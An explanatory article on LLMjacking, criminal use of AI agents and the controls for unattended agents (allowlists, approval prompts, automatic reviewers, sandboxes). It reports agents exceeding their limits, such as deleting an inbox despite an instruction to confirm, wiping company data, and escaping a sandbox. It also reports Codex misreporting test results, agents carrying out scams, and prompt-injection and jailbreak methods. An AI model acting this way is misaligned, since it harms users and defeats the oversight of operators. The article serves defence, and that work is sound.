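Before LLMjacking, people who broke into cloud accounts often used them to mine cryptocurrency. A miner has to start machines, keep them running without the owner noticing, and wait for the coins to add up. A thief with stolen model access can start selling requests within minutes, and those requests run on the AI company's hardware.

A victim can lose money faster when a thief sends requests through its account than when the thief rents GPUs. At $2 an hour each, 128 rented GPUs would take 163 days to cost $1 million. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May 2026 a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests through one company's account in two minutes, until the provider's rate limit slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, thought many of the requests came from a reseller's customers.

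A thief makes much less from stolen access than the victim loses. Reselling $1 million of stolen use brings in $30,000 at a 97% discount, or $500,000 at half price. Cryptocurrency mined with stolen access is also rarely worth as much as it costs the victim.

Mining has one advantage for a patient thief, because a slow loss is harder to notice. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner aimed at exposed model servers that limited itself to half the processor. A miner like this might run for months, while a stolen key that costs its owner $100,000 a day will probably stop working within days. Google still expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking, because they can make money by reselling access before the victim reacts.

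### What Symantec's decoy recorded

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent designed to run on stolen models. Its operators had set it up to look for AI models that anyone on the internet could use and have them plan further attacks. The model's owner would pay for the planning, and if the AI company noticed the misuse, it would close the owner's account.

Symantec found the agent by running a honeypot, or decoy server, that posed as an unprotected AI service. The operators took it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools for finding targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency miners. They also presented credential theft as ordinary programming work to get past commercial models' safety training. The agent was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for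 approval. A day later, the decoy received a second request with a script for installing a miner.

The operators wrote down a limit of 100,000 steps, but nobody has shown that the agent came near it. Reaching it would take more than 11 days at ten seconds a step. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models and trying stolen keys, so the figure measures general interest in such servers much more than this agent's activity.

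The decoy contained no working model and ran none of the tools, so it couldn't show whether a real model would have obeyed the instructions, whether the tools worked, or whether the agent had broken into anything. Symantec didn't say how many attackers or victims there were. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reported that the criminals had stolen data, which a decoy like this couldn't establish.

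The finding is still good evidence that somebody had built such an agent and was trying to use it. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes a precedent from March 2026, when a decoy run by Zenity received the full instructions of a known security-testing agent, aimed at a real website. Under those instructions, the agent had to take at least 2,000 steps and never ask permission. Instructions to keep going are a weak warning sign by themselves, though, because SkyPilot gave its research agent much the same ones.

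### Customers who pay for their own misuse

A person with an ordinary account can tell an agent to do something harmful, without a stolen key or prompt injection. The model may refuse, or the AI company may notice and close the account.

Mass account creation suits agents because websites try to detect fake users by their behavior, and an agent can imitate ordinary behavior with little effort. Google found that a contractor was building a platform intended to run more than 100,000 social media accounts on phones in the cloud. Language models would make new accounts look as if real people had been using them, and the accounts would then spread political messages. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients.

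The same investigation found an exposed server on which a group of agents used newly released security patches to develop attacks on websites that hadn't installed them. Google said this was the first time it had seen criminals automate both finding and exploiting such flaws without a person involved. The server held stolen data, so at least some break-ins had succeeded. It also held keys for several companies' models, and it is unclear whether the operator had paid for them.

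Cloud providers prohibit some workloads that would be harmless on a person's own computer. AWS, for example, forbids cryptocurrency mining without its written approval, partly because so many miners pay with stolen cards or use stolen accounts.

### How often agents refuse

An agent's refusals matter most when its user intends harm. *Preference Is Not Permission* and similar tests measure whether an agent respects its user's wishes, but respecting a malicious user's wishes would mean helping to cause the harm.

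*SafeArena* (2025) tested whether agents that used websites would refuse harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of them when the researchers asked directly. The open model Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused anything, even requests in openly offensive language. Another language model counted the refusals, and all the models tested are now very old.

A more recent study, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on real phones with 27 commercial apps. Its 144 tasks came from published violations of Chinese regulations, such as scams, harassment and fake reviews, and were written as plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. Five models each attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone. They completed 68.8% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50.

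In one run, GPT-5.4 posted fraudulent concert ticket offers and used a victim's profile to write a personalized scam message. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to issue a prescription, and bought an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. The developers of both models train them to refuse such tasks.

Open models refused less often. Of the four that the researchers compared, three never refused and the fourth refused 2.2% of the tasks. One of the four, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, averaged 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person. Speed matters more for scams than for a single purchase, because a scammer may need to contact thousands of people to find one who pays.

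The models could often identify requests as harmful but carried them out anyway. When the researchers asked GUI-Owl whether requests were harmful, it identified 68.8% of the harmful ones (the match with the completion rate is a coincidence). When given the same requests as tasks, it carried out almost all of them. A likely reason is that developers do most safety training on conversations, where the harmful output is usually text, whereas a harmful tap on a shopping page looks much like any other tap.

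The study probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. About 12% of the original tasks are in a category that includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. Chinese rules restrict these, but many people elsewhere would expect an agent to help with them. A fake review is also hard to recognise, because it differs from a real one only in intention. Neither problem applies to the ticket scam or the prescription. The agents used phones, and neither study tested the browser products now on sale, which have additional safeguards. So the results show that a model's safety training can fail badly when it acts through a screen, but they don't give a refusal rate for Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT.

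### What AI companies report

AI companies publish cases of misuse they have caught. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in some cases. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. The agent also made up some findings, so people had to check its results. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attempts at criminal use of Claude in more than two dozen countries.

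In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a general move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. Google's November findings were a little more reassuring, because the attack agents it had seen were fast but left obvious traces.

These reports are a useful record of what people try, but they can't show how common misuse is. Companies count only the misuse they detect, so a rise in cases may reflect more misuse or better detection. The reports also leave out most of what happens with open models on rented GPUs. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safety training, and the developer has no user account to close. The company renting out the GPU may then be the only business able to notice misuse.

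### What a compute seller can see

A cloud company can ask new customers for an identity document or a company registration and compare the names with sanctions lists. This discourages casual abuse and gives the police somewhere to start an investigation. A determined criminal can get past these checks with a stolen identity or a front company, and an LLMjacker avoids them by using an existing customer's account.

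Payment details are a cheaper check. A bank has usually identified the holder of a credit card, and a cloud company can refuse a card whose country doesn't match the customer's. Stolen cards pass until their owners complain. Prepaid balances protect the seller from unpaid bills but reveal little about who the customer is, especially at the GPU clouds that accept cryptocurrency.

Account history works better against thieves. The three-person agency usually spent about 50 cents a day, so $14,000 was about 28,000 times its usual daily spending. AWS could have held the requests until someone at the agency confirmed them. A seller has less reason to hold requests from a large company, whose spending may jump whenever it starts a new project, and a new account has no history to compare against.

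A seller can also watch network traffic without reading it, since the size, timing and destination of even encrypted messages are normally visible. A machine that contacts thousands of addresses in a minute is probably scanning, as the agent on DN42 planned to do, and a connection to a known mining service is suspicious on a machine rented for research. Criminals adapt to this as well. The miner Akamai found sent its traffic through a network of other machines, so there was no single address to block.

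A GPU provider knows how many GPUs a customer rents, how long they run and how busy they are. Cryptocurrency mining tends to keep a processor evenly busy for days, while training a large model involves heavy traffic between machines. The provider can use such patterns to infer roughly what kind of work a customer is doing, but hardly ever its purpose, because a model that writes scam messages puts the same load on a GPU as one that writes appointment reminders.

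The seller would have to look at the customer's data to learn what the rented machines are being used for. Hospitals, banks and AI developers rent machines on the understanding that it won't. Many customers encrypt their stored files, and some now use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the seller can't read it while a program runs. This protects patients' records and also hides misuse. The seller can still see the bill, the number of machines and their outside connections.

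Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms, because most customers are honest. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are abusing the service, and its monitor catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 90 abusers and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts will belong to an abuser. A provider that suspended them all would ruin many honest customers' overnight training runs. It makes more sense to respond to a flag by slowing the account down or asking its owner a question.

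### Proposals to identify customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some researchers want similar rules for cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, a threshold that would exempt almost everyone else.

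The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to check whether each customer was foreign. They would have had to record the names, addresses, payment sources, contact details and IP addresses of foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned their accounts. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A company with a good enough program against abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.

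The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers without being traced. Joe Biden's order, signed in 2023, added the reports on AI training. Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own order in place, so the department could still finish the part about identity.

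Without that rule, American law seems to impose no general duty on cloud companies to verify their customers. The companies are barred from serving people under US sanctions, which gives them a reason to check names. Under Commerce Department guidance from May 2025, they may also need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will use advanced chips to train a model for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled chips over the internet, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. These measures concern foreign governments and armed forces much more than fraud.

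The best argument for identifying customers is that it helps investigators after an attack. An attacker can rent a server for an hour, use it and delete it, and without a name investigators may have only an email address to follow. Identification also makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a cloud provider closes their account. If every seller has to identify customers, honest sellers don't lose business to careless ones.

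Its critics reply that serious criminals will get around it, while everyone else pays for it and hands over documents that may later be stolen. The checks would cost small cloud providers more per customer than they would cost AWS. American rules might also push foreign customers to sellers in other countries, where American investigators would learn less about them.

Critics of customer identification have the stronger case for the abuse described here. LLMjacking uses accounts whose owners are already identified. Mass fraud needs little computing power, since a model the size of GUI-Owl fits on a single good gaming card. A scheme with a high threshold would therefore miss it, while one with a low threshold would cover millions of harmless customers. Identification is easier to justify for large rentals, where a check costs little compared with the bill and the seller usually deals with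 the customer in person anyway.

### When an agent opens the account

An agent that signs up for a GPU cloud meets the same checks as a person: usually an email or phone code, sometimes a CAPTCHA, and then a payment method. It can probably pass them all if whoever runs it has given it a mailbox, a phone number and a card. OpenAI's early Operator agent reached the last payment step on a GPU rental site in most attempts. Signing up this way gives the seller the details of whoever runs the agent, which it needs because the agent itself can't owe money or be a customer.

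Requests for a photograph or an identity document are more likely to stop the agent and bring in the operator, and so are quotas. New AWS accounts often start with a quota of zero for the larger GPU machines, so the customer has to ask for more and may have to explain why. However, the agent can write that explanation, and it may be convincing.

An agent acting without its operator's knowledge has to obtain an identity and money. Models had trouble with identity checks in AISI's 2025 tests, and even a more capable model would have to deceive the seller as a human fraudster does. An agent that had cryptocurrency would find it easiest to rent from a cloud that accepts it and asks only for an email address.

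Most unattended agents never face sign-up checks, because their operators have already opened the account and given them a key. To catch a runaway or hijacked agent, a seller has to rely on the account's history and pattern of use. It could also send unusual requests, such as a tenfold increase in quota, to the account holder's phone for approval, provided the agent has no access to the phone.

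## Limits on an agent that runs alone

Websites and cloud companies see only part of what an agent does, so the operator has to set most of its limits. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks, with strict privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Operators can provide little oversight while they are asleep, so the other three measures matter more then.

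### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest limit to set is an instruction in the prompt. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, told OpenClaw, an agent on her Mac mini, to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it by messaging it from her phone, and Willison quotes her account of running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

An instruction like Yue's goes into the model's context with everything else the model reads. The model may give it too little weight, or an attacker may write text that seems to satisfy it. On a long run, the agent's software may shorten older parts of the context to make room, which can remove the instruction. An enforced limit is a program outside the model that compares each request with a rule and blocks any that break it. It works even if the model has misread the rule or is following an attacker's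 instructions.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, compared the two approaches on test websites. In one scenario, a browser agent was asked to summarise a page containing a two-sentence note, which claimed that the work was blocked until somebody approved an access request. Approving it would let an outside program into the user's account. In another, a note told the agent to send the account's billing events to an outside address. Without a defence, the agents followed the notes in all 73 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. It still approved the access request in 7 of 10 runs. On differently worded pages it did so in only 1 of 10, so a developer who had tested only those pages would have thought the instruction worked.

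Finally, Hossen had the website check each request against a list, fixed before the agent started, of what the task authorised. The agents sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, and the website blocked it every time. It also let through the legitimate request in all 73 control runs. Ordinary websites generally can't run this check yet, because they have no access to what the user asked the agent to do.

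Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a one-page rules file and put a filter in front of a test service. Agents tried to get past the filter in only 5 of 90 steps, and it blocked all 11 of their requests. Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made a difference. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the rules wastes less time on requests that the software will refuse. SkyPilot's agent appears to have stayed within 16 GPUs simply because the staff asked it to. But rules can also lower an agent's performance. Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the instruction file and 67.7% with it, because it followed a general rule in the file that conflicted with the tasks.

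### Accounts and credentials

A cloud provider checks what a request's access token permits and refuses anything else. This limit fails if the token permits more than the operator thinks. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had created a token to add and remove web domains at its hosting company, Railway. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the token also allowed every other operation, including deleting storage. In nine seconds, a coding agent used it to delete much of the company's data from the previous three months. The last available backup was three months old.

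PocketOS says Railway gave no warning about what the token could do. An operator can test a token before giving it to an agent by trying a harmless action that the token shouldn't allow, such as deleting an empty disk.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a program outside the agent's machine issues a new key every hour and the old one expires, a stolen key works for an hour at most. Operators should also check which other keys the agent can read. Dhuri's test software accidentally let every agent read the keys of four AI companies, and one agent printed all four.

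Websites seldom offer such narrow permissions, so an agent that needs only to read past orders can usually place new ones too. Giving the agent its own accounts, such as a separate mailbox and a shop login with no saved card, provides much of the same protection. InfoQ recommends a dedicated AWS account for each agent's work. The separation fails if the operator reconnects the accounts for convenience, for example by sharing a whole drive or forwarding all mail.

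Separate credentials also make it easier to tell which agent did something, and they let the operator revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package service they broke into in 2026. It removed the shared credential from new work on July 5 and 6, after discovering the break-in.

### Isolated machines and outbound limits

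An isolated machine runs the agent's commands away from the operator's files, password manager and browser. It can be a spare computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). When Zenity hijacked Comet, the attacker could take a 1Password vault because the vault was open on the same computer. Isolation can't protect files that the operator copies in, and a very capable agent may break out. On July 9, 2026, two of OpenAI's test agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

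Isolation also does not control what the agent sends to the internet. An outbound network limit does this by checking the address of each connection against a list. It can stop a hijacked agent from sending files to an attacker's server, or a cryptocurrency miner from contacting its mining service, without having to detect either activity. The list should contain the permitted addresses, and all others should be blocked, because nobody can list every harmful address.

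Limits on outbound connections tend to fail through an address they have to permit. When one of the two OpenAI agents tried to reach the internet, the outbound controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which agents were allowed to contact because they needed software. Allowing access to sites where anyone can publish, such as GitHub, is risky even without a software flaw, because an agent can post stolen data there.

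### Why people approve without reading

An approval prompt shows a person the proposed action and waits for an answer. The person may know things that no rule covers, for example that a colleague still needs the files the agent is about to delete, but approval only helps if they read the prompt. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, cyber agencies from five countries want high-impact actions to require human approval.

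Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

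The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may well take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But the decline over a session is harder to dismiss.

A person who reads every approval request will rarely find one worth refusing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, 720 of which would have required a person's approval. An automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720. A person spending 15 seconds on each request would need three hours to find those seven, and would read about 100 harmless requests for each one worth refusing. After the first few dozen, approving without reading will nearly always have caused no harm.

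Browser warnings had the same problem. *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* (Pan, 2026) cites a large field study of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, in which half of the people who clicked past a warning did so in under two seconds.

Some users get tired of permission prompts and switch them off. In Claude Code, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or contact websites.

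People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many who reject a plan probably just want a different one, but they have to read it to know that. An operator can therefore approve the plan, the budget and the list of websites before going to bed. If the agent asks for anything else overnight, the software should treat no answer as a refusal.

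### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, in which the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's reasons for acting. Instructions injected into a web page therefore can't reach the reviewing model directly, and the agent's reasoning can't sway it toward a bad decision.

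Anthropic's reviewer works in two steps. The first, a quick check, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones when used alone. Adding the second, a slower check of everything the first had flagged, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked about 77 of the 910 submissions SkyPilot's agent made, and the two checks together about four.

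In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same product, focused on this weakness by using deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to cancel a job without saying exactly which one. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 115 of 142 dangerous actions got through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes much of this to file edits, which the reviewer doesn't check inside the user's project.

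| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from its own staff's sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of agents going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% of reviewed requests, from real use |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

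The automated reviewers catch obvious dangers better than tired humans do, but they do badly when the user's request is ambiguous. In one case at Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that had queued deletions affecting training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it does not cover what the agent does inside its sandbox.

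Operators should also check that the reviewer is on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles only the approval requests Codex would otherwise show a person. If the operator has set approvals to "never", the reviewer receives no requests.

### Logs, alerts and a way to stop

An activity log records the agent's actions but doesn't block them. It is useful only if somebody reads it and the agent can't change it, so it should be stored in an account the agent can't access. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the log. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex performed with Dhuri's rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but the work failed more than half of Dhuri's tests.

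An alert still requires someone to act on it. OpenAI's staff looked into an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most serious alerts should stop an unattended agent automatically.

The stop control must also work when the agent ignores messages. Yue stopped her agent only by ending every process on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. An operator should be able to do that from a phone, through the cloud provider's controls or a program separate from the agent, and should test it before first leaving the agent to run overnight.

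### An overnight job on eight GPUs

Suppose an operator wants an agent to run training experiments of about 20 minutes each from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The agent needs eight GPUs, two documentation sites and one public dataset. It runs on a small isolated machine that the operator has already started and that has the necessary software installed.

| | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Eight GPUs of one type, in a separate account | A ninth GPU, other machines, changes to quotas or billing |
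| Cloud key | Starting, listing and stopping machines until 7 a.m. | Use from any address except the agent's machine |
| Websites | Reading the two documentation sites, signed in to nothing | All other sites, and submitting forms |
| Dataset | A read-only copy in the account | Changes to the original |
| Other connections | The cloud's control service and the AI model | Everything else, including sites that distribute software |

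Eight GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $160 for ten hours. The operator puts $200 of prepaid credit in the cloud account, with no automatic top-up, and sets a $30 hard cap on model fees. The agent can therefore spend at most $230, even if every other limit fails.

A program in a different account shuts down all the machines at 7 a.m., or earlier if an hour passes without a valid new result. If an automatic reviewer refuses three of the agent's actions in a row, the agent's software ends the run, as Claude Code does when nobody is there to ask. The operator gets a phone call if the agent requests a ninth GPU, if somebody tries to use the key from another address, or if the agent repeatedly contacts a forbidden address. A colleague gets the call if the operator doesn't answer within 15 minutes.

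Four things might then go wrong:

| Event | What acts | When | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A documentation page tells the agent to send its keys to a stranger | Outbound limit | At the first attempt | Results the operator can't trust |
| The agent keeps repeating a failing job | Check for new results | After one hour | $16 of GPU time, some model fees and the rest of the night |
| A thief gets the cloud key | Address rule, then expiry | At the first use, or 7 a.m. at the latest | None if the address rule works, otherwise up to $200 and the job |
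| The agent mines cryptocurrency on two GPUs | Outbound limit | When the miner tries to connect | Up to $40 of GPU time if nobody responds |

An attacker could still use the hostile page to get some data out. The page could contain a key to the attacker's own account at the same cloud provider, with instructions to store the data there, and the agent could connect because the provider's address is on the permitted list. There is little to steal if the dataset is public, but if it is confidential, the operator should keep the cloud key in a separate program that accepts only requests to start, list and stop machines.

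A loop that keeps producing valid but useless results would pass the hourly check and run until morning, costing up to $160. A thief with the cloud key would usually find the quota full, but could shut down the agent's machines and use the freed quota if the address rule failed. A thief with the model key could spend its $30 almost immediately.

The unrequested workload is the hardest to catch. An agent could train an extra model for its own purposes without the network connection that a miner needs. The operator could find this training only by comparing the programs on each machine with the planned experiments, and an agent that controls the machine may be able to disguise the programs. The timer and the credit still limit the cost.

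### What the limits cost

These limits will sometimes block legitimate work. If the operator forgets to install a package, an agent running overnight can't download it, and the job stops. A documentation site may load some of its pages from an address that isn't on the allowlist. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

False alarms are hard to avoid. Ordinary software often connects to its maker's servers to check for updates, so calling the operator about every refused connection would wake them all night. A slow but useful experiment could also trigger the hourly check. Billing for the machines stops when this happens, so the operator mostly loses time, and saving progress regularly reduces that loss.

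Setting all this up could easily take several hours the first time, which is a lot for a job that costs $160. The full setup makes sense for an operator who will reuse it or whose agent handles private data. For a single experiment on public data, a separate account with prepaid credit and a timer gives most of the financial protection.

### Closing down after a stop

Stopping the agent ends only the program that chooses the next action. The cloud provider keeps running the machines the agent rented because it isn't notified that the agent has stopped. Keys work until they expire or someone revokes them, and a shop will still ship an order the agent placed. The access that Hossen's agents approved would also have remained in place after their sessions ended.

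The operator should use a separate administrator credential for the clean-up, and work in this order:

1. Stop the agent from outside and cancel any scheduled restart. Otherwise it may undo the later steps.
2. Revoke its keys, including any it created, and sign its browser out of every site. Deleting a key may not cancel temporary keys already issued from it, so the operator may have to block those separately. Remove any new users, connected apps and mail-forwarding rules.
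3. Cancel pending orders, payments and scheduled messages, starting with whatever will go out soonest.
4. Disconnect any machine that may be attacking others, then copy the logs and disks. Shutting a machine down can erase the evidence. Eight GPUs cost $4 for the 15 minutes this might take.
5. Turn off anything that starts machines automatically, then shut down the machines in every region. Delete leftover disks and load balancers, which also cost money.
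6. Check the account for new activity the next day, and the bill once the billing data has caught up.

The later check matters because the first clean-up can miss something. On July 5 OpenAI took its package service offline, preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Three days later, agents exploited a different flaw in the same service and reached the internet.
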